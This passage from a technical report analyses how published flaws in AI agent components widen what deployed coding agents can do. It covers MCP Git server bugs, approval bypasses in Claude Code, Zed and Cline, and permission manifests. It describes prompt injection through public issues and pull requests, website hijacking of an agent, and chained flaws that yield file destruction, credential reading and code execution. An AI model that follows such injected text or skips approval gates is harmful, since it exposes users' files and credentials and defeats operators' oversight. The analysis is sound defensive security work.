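Scopes of this kind do not cover the Git server that Agents R and D share. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, defines it for connections over HTTP, and advises against using it for local servers that run over stdio. An earlier version of the page says local servers should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. If Agent D's token is among those settings, the Git server may also receive the token, although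 it does not need it. To find out, the operator would have to check how the client starts each server.

Settings files and sandboxes act at different points. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent skills, explains that the harness determines which tools are available and how the agent gets authorisation to use them, while the operating system limits the whole process. A rule in a settings file can stop the model from calling a file-deletion tool, but it may not stop a script that deletes the same file, because the harness receives only the command that starts the script. A sandbox that makes the folder read-only blocks both deletions.

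Some settings that look like restrictions do not limit what an agent can do. For example, MCP clients could send servers a list of folders to work in, known as roots. IntuitionLabs' consultancy guide *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) describes roots as advisory, meaning that they do not confine a server to those folders. Model Context Protocol lists an April 2026 proposal to deprecate roots, with the status "final". If an operator recorded "one project folder" for Agent D because of its roots, the record would show where the server was meant to work, but the server might still be able to reach other folders.

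A cloud role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to a user or program. The provider checks the role outside the agent's machine, so an altered settings file cannot add permissions to it. The provider checks which identity is behind a request, but not why the request was made. If an injected instruction causes Agent D to launch software, the provider receives a valid token and a permitted action, just as it would if the developer had asked for the launch.

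### Proposals for a common permission manifest

An operator who wants a single description of an agent's permissions has to assemble it from these places. A common manifest would at least standardise the declared permissions. Several people have proposed one for tools or skills, but neither MCP nor the Agent Skills format appears to have adopted any.

The format for skills already has a field that resembles a permission list, `allowed-tools`. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and marks it as experimental. The example given, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, pre-approves `git` and `jq` shell commands and a tool for reading. Another field, `compatibility`, accepts up to 500 characters of free text about matters such as network access. No field lists the credentials a skill needs. Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified"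 and gave `allowed-tools` as an example.

The effect of a skill's `allowed-tools` field depends on the agent. Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all other tools available. According to the documentation of the security platform Dreadnode, the field is advisory and the platform's runtime does not enforce it. Platforms also add their own fields, which other platforms silently ignore, according to *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a small project's documentation page. Atlassian's proposal, for example, puts the required scopes in a separate manifest for its own platform.

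Pandey and colleagues list four discussions in the Agent Skills repository about adding fields for credentials, capabilities, required permissions and access to the environment. All four were still open on 28 August 2026, and the specification contains none of the proposed fields.

Such changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can be formally proposed in a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that describes a new feature or process and explains the rationale for it. SEP-2385, "Tool authorization manifest", starts from the same gap, the lack of a standard way to declare what a tool needs. It does not appear in an MCP index of proposals that runs to 5 October 2026 and lists only those with the status Accepted or Final. This is good evidence that MCP had not adopted the manifest by then, but not proof, because the index may be incomplete.

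The proposals for richer annotations are also absent from the index. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, refers to six competing proposals and lists four, all drafts, for discussion. One, by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would label trust and sensitivity. Another, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would let a tool's annotations vary from call to call and keep the fixed ones as a fallback. The group can only recommend changes.

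There is a serious argument against putting more into annotations. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of one proposal because he could not see what a client would do differently with the information. The March blog post applies the same test to every new proposal, and recommends that if a label is useful only when it is true, the limit should be enforced elsewhere, for example through authorisation. This rule is sound for a client deciding whether to allow a call, but re-scoring can use less reliable information. An operator could use an unenforced declaration to decide which grants to inspect first, provided that the declaration never lowers an agent's rating by itself.

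Agreeing on a vocabulary may be harder than agreeing on a file format. *chmod for AI Agents* (Dumbris, 2026) describes three models that emerged in a single month. One uses Unix-style permission letters, another gives each service its own scopes, and a third uses information-flow labels, which follow data as it moves between tools. The letters could record that Agent D may write a file, but only the labels could record that the text it writes came from a public issue.

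The changes adopted in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) concern access to servers. One finished proposal lets company administrators control which servers people may use. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says the July 2026 refinements add no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. A company can use the administrator controls to keep Agent D away from an unapproved remote server, but they do not describe what Agent D can do with the servers it has.

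### AgentRiskBOM

An operator could also keep such a description without waiting for the protocol. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a companion record for what an agent may do. The record has ten groups of fields, which could hold entries like these for Agent D.

| Field group | Possible entry for Agent D |
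|---|---|
| Agent identity | Developer's assistant, with its owner and version |
| Model | Provider, model version and where it runs |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of the instructions, and public issues as untrusted input |
| Tools | Git and filesystem servers, their permissions and side effects |
| Memory and data | What the agent retains, for how long, and how sensitive it is |
| Orchestration | Network access, code execution and any sandbox |
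| Autonomy and authority | No approval gates, and whether an emergency stop exists |
| Links between agents | Not applicable |
| Audit | Which prompts, tool calls and approvals the operator logs |
| Provenance | Date, signature and a reference to the SBOM |

The record also covers credential scope. An operator can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, or let it take its value from another document. The reference to the SBOM supplies the link that the agentic posture vulnerability lacked, because a team could search the SBOM for mcp-server-git and follow the reference back to Agent D.

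Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including Aider, AutoGPT and PrivateGPT. All 13 records passed an automatic format check, and those for each type of agent were more than 75% complete on average, which indicates that the fields suit quite different designs. Seven agents had both high autonomy and high-risk tools, as rated on the paper's own scales. The records describe the published projects, so an operator's copy of AutoGPT could have different credentials and approvals.

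The AgentRiskBOM authors compared their record with existing ones by listing 16 capabilities and giving each format 1 point for full coverage and 0.5 for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an ordinary SBOM 1, and two kinds of record for AI models 1.5 and 2. But the authors chose the capabilities themselves. None of the older formats is designed to record 13 of them, such as approval gates and tool permissions, and AgentRiskBOM received full marks on exactly those 13. A list with more entries about packages and licences would have favoured the SBOM. The comparison does establish that an SBOM has no place for an agent's permissions, but a reader could also confirm this from the SBOM's fields.

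A similar test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether each record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM covered all the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM. Here too, the authors wrote both the scenarios and the fields.

The experiment most relevant to re-scoring concerned changes over time. Dutta and Moharir altered the 13 records by adding tools, widening permissions, removing approval gates or switching off logs, with up to three random changes for each agent. Their comparison program found and correctly classified all 33 changes. Dutta and Moharir had chosen the types of change, and each one altered a field that the program reads, so a working program should get a perfect result. They say themselves that the program only finds changes within the record and does not discover vulnerabilities.

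The program would miss two kinds of change. If someone widened Agent D's token in the cloud provider's console and did not update the record, the program would have nothing to compare. A new advisory would also leave every field unchanged, even though the agent's effective authority might be greater than the record suggests. The paper acknowledges that the record depends on accurate declarations. It also describes a risk score, based on some of the fields and intended to aid human review.

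### What skills declare, contain and do

Pandey and colleagues measured how accurate such declarations are for skills. They examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They sampled the middle of the popularity range, leaving out the most popular skills and those with no users, so the results don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

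A language model read every file in each skill and noted what the skill could make an agent do, such as run shell commands or read credentials. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox, while the system recorded processes, tool calls and network activity. For most skills, a model from a different company assessed the recording. Earlier studies had run only skills that already looked suspicious, but this one also ran apparently harmless skills, so it could show how much authority they use.

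Declarations were rare and often wrong. Of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata, 770 used the `allowed-tools` field. Of these, 457 (59%) left out something that their files could do, and 304 (39%) declared something for which their files gave no evidence, including 157 that did both. The declarations of the remaining 166 (22%) matched their files. The comparison excluded credentials and environment access, which the field cannot express.

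If a skill omits shell commands from its tool list, a reviewer may underestimate what the skill can do, but the agent still asks for approval before running them. If a skill lists a tool it does not need, the agent stops asking for approval to use that tool, so a longer list can remove a control even though it appears to disclose more.

Understatement is unusual in permission systems. Earlier studies of Android apps and browser extensions found developers mostly ask for too much. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since an app cannot use a permission it did not request, whereas a skill can use anything the agent's session allows. Authors on ClawHub filled in the field almost twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations understated what the skill uses, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

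The test runs gave another picture again. The shares for the runs follow from the study's counts.

| Capability | Share of skills with evidence in the files | Share of skills with such activity in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 50% | 8% |
| Writing files | 31% | 41% |
| Network requests | 31% | 5% |
| Credential access | 13% | 5% |

Lower figures for the runs are expected because one session uses only a small part of what a skill can do. The figure for file writing is higher for the runs, probably because the agent also writes files for its own purposes. Most skills ran once, with no comparison run without the skill, so the skill's file writing cannot be separated from the agent's own. In a smaller group with comparison runs, shell use and environment access occurred every time, even without the skill.

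The runs also recorded activity that could be compared with the declarations for 91 of the skills that declared tools, and 54 of these did something they had not declared. When the researchers looked for risks instead of single capabilities, they flagged 3,339 skills by reading the files or running the skill, but both methods flagged only 978. Reading found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while running found them in one. Running more often found harm that could spread beyond the skill itself. An operator who used only one method would miss many of the skills that the other flags.

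Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, builds and operates the scanner that produced these numbers. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and the underlying reports are not public. A language model assigns the capability labels. The researchers read 140 skills with benign verdicts in full and found no missed threat, but this checked the verdicts on malicious intent, not the capability labels. The broad finding that few skills declare anything is more reliable, because it only requires counting filled-in fields.

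A new skill would give Agent D no new credentials, because a skill uses the ones already available in the session, but it could direct the agent to use the deployment token for a purpose the operator never considered. In the sample, 397 skills combined credential access with network access, and most of those judged to have high or critical exposure showed no sign of malicious intent. An operator who screened only for malicious skills would let such a skill through.

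An operator who reads every file before installing a skill sees only the code as it is at that time. Of the 2,871 skills that depended on other software, 2,830 had at least one dependency with no fixed version. Agent D could therefore run different code next month with the same skill, grants and declaration.

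## How a flaw widens what an agent can do

An unpinned dependency can bring a new flaw into Agent D while the agent's grants stay the same. The flaw matters for the agent if it lets somebody cause an effect that was not possible before. That effect becomes possible on the day the operator installs the affected version, and the advisory only makes the flaw known, to attackers as well as to the operator.

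### Reachable effects with and without the flaw

Let *D* be one deployed agent together with its components, grants, sources of input and controls. *E*(*D*) is the set of effects that are reachable in *D* when every component works as documented, and *E*(*D*, *v*) is the set when a component has the flaw *v*. The widening *W* consists of the effects that exist only with the flaw:

*W*(*D*, *v*) = *E*(*D*, *v*) − *E*(*D*)

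Most flaws have a precondition, something that must be true of a deployment before anyone can use the flaw there. If the precondition isn't met, even a severe flaw adds nothing to what the agent can do.

Each reachable effect is a triple of who can trigger an action, what the action does to which resource, and which approval gate stands before it. A list of actions alone would miss many flaws. For example, Agent R can change a file in its repository if text in a pull request leads the model to try and a person then approves. The triple is (author of a pull request, change a file in the repository, a person's approval). If a flaw in the harness lets the change go through before anyone sees it, the list of actions stays the same, but the triple (author of a pull request, change a file in the repository, no gate) is new. Another flaw might add only a party, so that an agent that took instructions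 only from its developer also takes them from a stranger.

In these sets, only the weakest gate counts for each party and action, because requiring approval in one tool gives no protection if another tool does the same thing without asking. An effect belongs in the set if it can happen at all, even if most attempts fail. A model that usually ignores injected instructions makes an attack less likely, but the effect stays in the set because no program outside the model would refuse the action. *E*(*D*) also describes what the agent can do, which may be more than its operator intended. If a tool that should only list services has a token that can launch them, the ability to launch them is already part of *E*(*D*), and no advisory will reveal it.

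### Kinds of widening in published advisories

Published flaws differ in which part of the triple they change.

| What the flaw changes | Example | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource scope | Git server, CVE-2025-68145 | Git tools work on one repository | They work on every repository in reach |
| Kind of action | Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | A tool shows the differences between versions | The same tool can overwrite files |
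| Approval gate | Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284, and Zed, CVE-2025-55012 | A person confirms the action first | Nobody confirms it |
| Triggering party | Cline Kanban, CVE-2026-44211 | The developer instructs the agent | Any website the developer visits can do so |
| None of these | A flaw that only crashes a tool server | The agent works | The agent stops |

The missing path check in the Git server enlarges the resource scope because it lets the tools perform the same operations in more places. According to GitHub, the corrected server follows any file system links to find the real locations of the configured repository and the requested path before it runs a Git operation. A link inside the repository therefore no longer gives the agent access to locations outside it.

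A second flaw in the same server changes what a tool can do. GitHub's advisory on argument injection in mcp-server-git (2025) concerns the tools for showing differences and switching between versions. The server passed some of the caller's input to Git unchecked, so a call could overwrite a file. Cyata found that the new content is usually empty, so the call erases the file's contents. The advisory's weakness class, CWE-88, correctly describes the input-handling mistake, but it doesn't show that a tool for reading can now write. An operator needs to know this if approvals depend on whether a tool reads or writes. Command injection goes further, because it lets an attacker run commands of their choice through a tool with one fixed job.

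Claude Code normally asks for confirmation before it acts, except for commands on a list of safe ones. GitHub's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) reports that this list was too broad, so the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. To exploit this reliably, an attacker needed a way to place untrusted text in the model's context. *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the flaw as CWE-78, operating system command injection. The flaw bypassed confirmation rather than giving Claude Code a new ability to run commands, as the class alone would suggest. Version 1.0.4 fixed it, and Anthropic has since forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update.

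The code editor Zed had a similar problem with a different weakness class. OSV's *Zed AI Agent Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes how the editor's agent could run commands without the approval Zed otherwise requires, by creating or changing a project's configuration file. Version 0.197.3 fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025) classifies it as CWE-284, improper access control, and lists limiting the agent's access to files as a workaround. The workaround indicates that the flaw added nothing if an operator had already prevented the agent from writing to that configuration file.

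A flaw published in May 2026 let outsiders give instructions to an agent. Cline is an open-source coding agent, and its Kanban feature shows the agent's tasks on a board in the browser, using a small server on the developer's machine. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) explains that developers trusted the agent because they assumed only they could communicate with it. But the Kanban server did not check who was connecting. According to GitHub's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026), any website that a developer visited while the server was running could read file paths, task descriptions and chat messages, enter instructions into a running agent's terminal, or end the agent's tasks.

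The flaw mostly let a website trigger actions that Cline could already take, and it gave the agent no new tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the agent processed the website's instructions as if the developer had typed them. By default, it also ran commands and changed files without asking. The exception is the workspace data, which the website gets directly from the server. The people who found the flaw recommended turning off the default setting that skips approvals. This should help if the developer answers approval requests somewhere the website cannot reach, but if the answers go through the same terminal, the website might be able to supply them too.

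The weakness classes for the Cline flaw, missing authentication and missing validation of a connection's origin, are more useful than those for Claude Code and Zed because both suggest that an unauthorized party can gain access. The version data are less useful because the sources disagree. The text of GitHub's advisory says the flaw is in the package kanban, tested at version 0.1.59, but its structured fields list the package cline up to 2.13.0. The CVE Program's record of the same title (2026), published on 1 June, also lists cline and reports no publicly available patch. However, Infosecurity Magazine quotes an executive of the security firm Bugcrowd who gives Kanban 0.1.66 as the corrected version. An operator would have to record the versions of both packages, because an agent with a corrected Kanban server may still match the advisory through its version of cline.

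A flaw that only crashes a component does not widen what anyone can do through the agent. Suppose a malformed repository could crash Agent R's Git server. Reviews would stop, and the flaw might have a high severity score because CVSS counts lost availability, but nobody could do anything new through Agent R. The ability to end Cline's tasks is close to this case. A crash can still have consequences elsewhere. If the team's merging software treats a missing review as consent, the author of a pull request could benefit from the crash by avoiding review, and the operator should record that effect for the merging software.

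Occasionally an advisory concerns software that should not be on the machine. GitHub's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which has Low severity and no weakness class, covers version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the advisory, users who installed that version should check for an unexpected installation of OpenClaw, a different AI agent. If they find one, the machine has been hosting a second agent with no deployment record, and all of that agent's reachable effects are new.

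### The Git server flaws on Agents R and D

Cyata reported the missing path check, the overwriting of files, and a flaw in the tool for creating repositories. GitHub's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) describes the third flaw. The installed version determines which of the three flaws an agent has.

Sources differ on which version corrected the path check. The CVE Program's record lists 2025.12.17, but it advises upgrading "upon release", so it was written before that version came out. GitHub's revised advisory, which is later and comes from the project itself, lists 2025.12.18, as do Cyata and GitLab's advisory database. Infosecurity Magazine gives the affected releases as those before 8 December 2025, which matches neither version. Operators with 2025.12.17 installed should treat it as affected.

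| Installed version of the Git server | Missing path check | Overwriting of files | Repository creation anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025.9.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From 2025.9.25, but before 2025.12.18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2025.12.18 or later | No | No | No |

The maintainers removed the creation tool almost three months before they published the advisory about it. An operator who updated in October therefore fixed one of the flaws without knowing it existed, but the other two remained.

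Suppose Agents R and D both run version 2025.7.1, which has all three flaws. Agent R's operator has confined the server to the repository under review, and the container holds no other repository. The harness asks a person before it calls any tool labelled as writing. Agent D's operator has not set a repository limit. The filesystem server may open one project folder, and the cloud token is in a file outside that folder. The table's first row gives the effects without any flaw, and each later row gives what one flaw would add by itself.

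| | Agent R | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | The author of a pull request can have the agent read the repository, or change it with a person's approval | The author of a public issue can have the agent change any repository in reach, change files in the project folder and launch software, all without approval |
| Missing path check | Nothing, because there is no other repository | Nothing, because there is no limit to defeat |
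| Overwriting of files | The author can destroy files in the container without approval | The author can destroy any file that the Git server can write |
| Repository creation | The author can create repositories elsewhere in the container, with a person's approval | The author can read any folder that the Git server can reach |

Cyata's claim that the flaws work on any configuration "out of the box" is fair for the overwriting and creation flaws, but not for the path flaw, because a default installation has no repository limit to bypass.

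The overwriting flaw widens what Agent R can do because the approval gate, which was meant to cover every write, identifies writes by the tool's label. A tool for showing differences would normally count as reading, so its overwrites would not need approval. If the harness required approval for every call and displayed the call's full contents, a person would at least have a chance to notice the overwrite. If the container's files were read-only, the flaw would give the agent no new abilities. The harm is limited because the container holds no credentials and the operator can rebuild it.

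Taken alone, the creation flaw is the most serious of the three for Agent D. The agent could already use the cloud token, but the flaw also lets it read the file that contains the token. Cyata notes that the Git server only loads such files into the model's context and does not send them anywhere, but Agent D can send data out by launching software on rented servers. An outsider might then obtain the token and use it from elsewhere. Shutting Agent D down would not stop this, and the operator would have to cancel the token with the cloud provider.

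### Effects that need two components or two flaws

Cyata's researchers could read and destroy files with the Git server alone, but could not run a program. A filesystem server can write files in its permitted folders, but it also has no tool for running programs. With both servers present, the researchers ran code on the machine. They used the creation flaw to create a repository in a folder the filesystem server could write to, and the files written there changed how Git behaved.

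For Agent D, the combination adds the triple (author of a public issue, run a program on the developer's machine, no gate). Agent D could already launch software with its cloud token, but a program on the developer's machine can use anything else that the developer's account can open. Agent R does not gain this ability because it has no second tool that writes files.

An agent can write files through a filesystem server or through the built-in tools of a code editor such as Cursor or Windsurf. Cyata found that most setups had one or the other, though some of these routes have since become more restricted. An operator who searched the inventory only for the filesystem server's package name would miss agents that work inside such an editor.

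Flaws can combine, as components can. If Agent R's path check had worked, the creation tool could have made a new repository elsewhere in the container, but the other Git tools would not have opened it. With only the path flaw, the other tools could have left the repository under review, but there would have been no other repository for them to open. With both flaws, the agent can read any folder in the container once a person has approved the new repository. The joint widening *W*(*D*, {*v*, *w*}) of two flaws *v* and *w* can therefore be larger than *W*(*D*, *v*) and *W*(*D*, *w*) put together. Techzine, a technology news site, likewise reported that the Git server flaws would have interested attackers much less on their own.

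A program that computes a widening for each advisory separately and then merges the results can miss the most harmful effect. It has to consider all of an agent's unrepaired flaws and grants together, as researchers do with attack graphs, which chart how separate conditions lead to an attack. It also has to repeat the computation for each new grant, as it does for each new advisory. An agent with an old Git server becomes more dangerous when its operator adds a filesystem server, even if nobody publishes a new advisory.

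An update can also remove more than the flaw it was meant to fix. Version 2025.9.25 removed only the creation tool, but the route Cyata used to run code no longer works without it.

Some of these effects may not need a flaw. If Agent D's filesystem server can already write to the internal settings of a repository that the Git server uses, the agent might run programs even with a fully corrected Git server. The effect would then belong to *E*(*D*), and no update would remove it. Cyata's advice to check which servers run together is therefore still useful after the update.

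### Seventeen approvals that covered something else

Agent R's protection depends mainly on a person who approves each write. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published advisories in which an approval or a similar permission existed but did not cover what the product then did. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code.

Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory or its CVE record had to name a corrected version, a permission (an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy) and a lasting effect outside the permission's scope. The rules excluded forged approvals, command-parsing errors, and effects that occurred without approval. The last exclusion would probably apply to the Claude Code and Zed flaws described above. Santos-Grueiro also set aside four ambiguous advisories.

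In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, and nothing had to change between the approval and the action. In one OpenClaw case, the text shown to the approver left out some of a command's arguments. In another, an approval to run on one machine also worked on a different machine. In the other five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, an approval for a script remained valid after someone had rewritten the script.

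The catalogue of weakness types has a class, CWE-367, for programs that check something and then use it after it may have changed. Vendors assigned it to four of the five advisories in which something changed after the approval, and to none of the other 12. In this small sample, the class is a good sign of such a change, but an operator who used it to search for failed approvals would miss 13 of the 17. Searching for several classes together might find more, though Santos-Grueiro reports on no other class. But the missing approvals in Claude Code and Zed fall under two other classes, neither of which mentions approval.

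Each correction checks only one fact, usually when the action runs. In seven cases the product now records more about an approval or shows more to the approver, such as the arguments of a command that a user has chosen to always allow. Approvals that users saved earlier lack this added detail, so an operator who installs such an update should find out what happens to them.

Thirteen of the 17 cases come from one product, so the proportions may not hold for other agents, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim a general failure rate. One author also made all the judgements about what failed. A language model independently coded the corrections in 12 of the advisories, and its coding of which part of the authorisation the correction checks matched Santos-Grueiro's in 11. Its output also matched 18 of the 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

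Some widely used software has a similar weakness by design. LangChain's approval component matches each approval to a waiting call by its position in the list. The coding agent OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. According to Santos-Grueiro, neither rereads the approval policy or checks outside systems again when the tool runs. In a scripted test with a ticket service, LangChain carried out all 14 attempted writes, eight of them without valid authority. For an agent built this way, an action on an outdated approval already belongs to *E*(*D*), so the operator would have to examine the framework to find it rather than wait for an advisory.

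If Agent R's harness had one of the 17 flaws, someone who opens a pull request might get a harmful change through by having the reviewer approve a harmless one. Most of these flaws would add nothing to what Agent D can do, because it has no approvals to get around. One possible exception is a Claude Code flaw that extended a user's trust in one folder to another folder's hooks (commands that the agent runs automatically at certain points). That flaw could let a new party act through Agent D.

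### An agent that may already run any command

Suppose Agent D's operator adds a tool that runs any command on the developer's machine without approval. The tool can do only what the developer's account may do. If the Git server runs under that same account, the Git server flaws don't widen what Agent D can do, because it could already run programs and read and destroy every file that the account can reach. A flaw in the server can still add effects if the server runs under an account with more rights, or holds a credential that the developer's account cannot read.

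A flaw can widen what even this agent can do by letting a new party trigger its actions. Cline was close to this case because it ran commands without asking by default. The Kanban flaw would hardly have changed a list of Cline's actions, but it changed the set of triples a great deal, because any website the developer visited could now trigger every action that the agent could take on the developer's instruction.

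Agent D is a harder test than Cline because it reads public issues, which anyone can write. A flaw like Cline's would still add risk, even though the party "anyone" already appears in *E*(*D*). Text in an issue reaches the model as material to work on, and the model may ignore an instruction in it. The Kanban flaw let a website enter instructions in the developer's place, which the agent is much more likely to follow. The definition doesn't capture this difference because it records only whether an effect is possible. If it also recorded the channel, "anyone, through a public issue" and "anyone, through the developer's terminal" would be different entries, and the flaw would count as widening Agent D too.

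An empty widening is no evidence that an agent is safe, because the agent may already be able to do harm without the flaw. In the case that Salomon and colleagues describe, the developers' agents could delete live database tables while every component worked as documented, so the deletion was part of *E*(*D*) from the start. If an operator looked only at widenings, removing all of an agent's limits would appear to make most advisories harmless, and restoring the limits would appear to make things worse. For example, if Agent D's operator removes the command tool, *E*(*D*) shrinks, but the overwriting and creation flaws, which added nothing while the tool was there, again widen what the agent can do until somebody updates the Git server.

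## Why no general mapping exists

Working out what the Git server flaws added to Agents R and D took a person. Someone had to read three advisories, check how each operator had started the server, and compare the answers with each agent's files, credentials and approvals. A general mapping would let a program do this for any agent. It would be a function *M* that takes an advisory *a* about a flaw *v*, together with the deployment record *r* of an agent *D*, and returns the widening:

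*M*(*a*, *r*) = *W*(*D*, *v*)

The same function would have to work for a tool server, a code editor and a harness, without a new method for each product.

In a fixed lookup table, *T*(*a*), some entries would be wrong or incomplete for particular agents, though the table would be simpler because it would list one permission for each advisory and need no deployment record. For the Git server's missing path check, the entry might be "use other repositories", but the flaw adds that ability to neither Agent R nor Agent D. For the overwriting flaw, the entry might be "destroy files", which is true of both agents but omits how much more Agent D can destroy.

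### The argument against a lookup table

The case against such a table has four premises:

1. An advisory names code and versions. It does not list the credentials, paths and approvals of the agents that run the code.
2. Products do not share a vocabulary for permissions, so the table has no common set of entries.
3. What a flaw adds can depend on the agent's other tools, as it does when an agent has both the Git server and a filesystem server.
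4. An attacker may have to trigger the flaw through text that a model reads, and a model's response to such text is not fixed.

The lack of a shared vocabulary is mostly an accident of today's formats, but agreeing on one would take a lot of work. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 server projects. GitHub's official server alone offers more than 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Almost all client programs enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, so a list of permissions can go out of date without the operator doing anything. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory entry that lists permissions such as "read:/data" next to a server's name and version, but the proposal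 has neither a ratified standard nor a prototype.

Better advisory formats would solve only part of the problem. New fields could record a flaw's precondition and effect, but not the fact that Agent D has a cloud token, because the Git server's maintainers don't know that Agent D exists.

The dependence on other tools would also remain. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for tools that could serve in an attack requiring three different capabilities. It found at least one such tool in 370 servers, but only two servers had all three capabilities. To use any of the other 368, an attacker would need an agent that also had tools from elsewhere, and a table entry for one server could not record that dependence.

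A better format would not make models predictable either. Salomon and colleagues point out that an agent with the same settings may change a database in one session and transfer a credential in another, because it chooses its own steps. However, the mapping can ignore how often a model follows an injected instruction, because a widening already counts every possible effect. An operator who wants to know how likely the effect is still has to consider that frequency.

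Together the premises rule out the lookup table but not *M*, because *M* also takes the deployment record as input, which can list the agent's other tools, its credentials and its approval gates. Because flaws can combine, *M* must take all of an agent's unrepaired advisories at once. The remaining obstacle is practical. Somebody has to write down each flaw's precondition and effect in a form that a program can use, and in terms that match the record. Researchers have attempted comparable work for phones, attackers' techniques and computer networks.

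### Android permission maps

An Android app must request permissions, for example to read the user's contacts, and the system refuses any call that needs a permission the app lacks. In 2011 the official documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 methods, the functions that an app can call. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) determined the requirements for the other methods by experiment. They altered Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then called as many of the system's methods as they could. They generated the first tests automatically, repaired the ones that failed by hand with a second tool they wrote themselves, and then manually checked the resulting map of methods to permissions.

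The tests covered 85% of Android's programming interface. They revealed permission requirements for 1,259 methods and six errors in the documentation. The researchers' program, Stowaway, used the map to compare the permissions apps requested with those their code needed. About a third of 940 apps requested more than they needed, and more than half of those had only one unnecessary permission.

Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *PScout*, built a similar map by analysing the code of four Android versions, from 2.2 to 4.0, without running it. They found that finer permissions allow tighter limits on an app but make the permission list harder to keep stable as the system changes. According to the University of Toronto, others extended PScout to many later versions, and people downloaded the resulting maps more than 60,000 times.

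These maps were possible because Android 2.2 had a closed list of 134 permissions and made nearly all of its checks through one mechanism, which the researchers could modify. An agent's harness, operating system and cloud provider each make their own checks, and there is no single place to log them all. Even on Android, a plain table from method to permission was not quite enough, because some methods needed different permissions depending on the values passed to them or the order of the calls. The researchers had to resolve these cases by hand. Agents have many more such cases. For example, Agent D's tool for writing files can change a harmless note or the settings that start its tool servers, depending only on the path.

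The method carries over to a single platform that enforces its own list of permissions. Agent D's operator could run its tools in a test account, log which permissions the cloud provider checks, and issue a token with only those. This would show which permissions the tools need when they work as intended, but not what access a flaw adds.

Android also limits the damage from a flaw that nobody has analysed, because an attacker who takes over an app normally gets only that app's permissions. The limit can fail if another app acts on the first one's behalf. *Detecting Capability Leaks in Android-based Smartphones* (Grace, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) examined eight flagship phones for such leaks. A sandbox can set a similar limit for an agent. Whatever flaw the Git server has, its effects on Agent R's side stay inside the container unless the attacker can also escape from it. This limit is useful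 on the day an advisory appears, but it overstates how much the flaw widens what the agent can do, since the agent could already do some of what the sandbox allows.

### From flaws to attackers' techniques

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use, and has a method for linking CVE records to it. *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (Høst, Lison and Moonen, 2025) describes how an analyst using this method fills in up to three slots. The exploitation technique is how an attacker uses the flaw, the primary impact is what the attacker gains directly, and the secondary impact is what that gain makes possible. For instance, if a program sends data unencrypted, the attacker listens to network traffic, obtains credentials and logs in with a valid account.

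This is closer to a widening than the Android maps are, because it starts from a flaw and records a gain. The primary impact resembles the action in a reachable effect. But a technique such as "data destruction" doesn't specify the resource or the approval gate, so the overwriting flaw would get the same label for Agents R and D.

The analysts' records also show that a description of the flaw is not enough to identify its secondary impacts. Høst and colleagues used 296 records of flaws that attackers had exploited. Of these, 180 had no secondary impact, while one had twelve, which the researchers could hardly trace back to MITRE's rules. A likely reason is that an attacker's next step depends on the surrounding system. The ability to read any accessible file is far more useful to an attacker on Agent D's machine than in Agent R's container.

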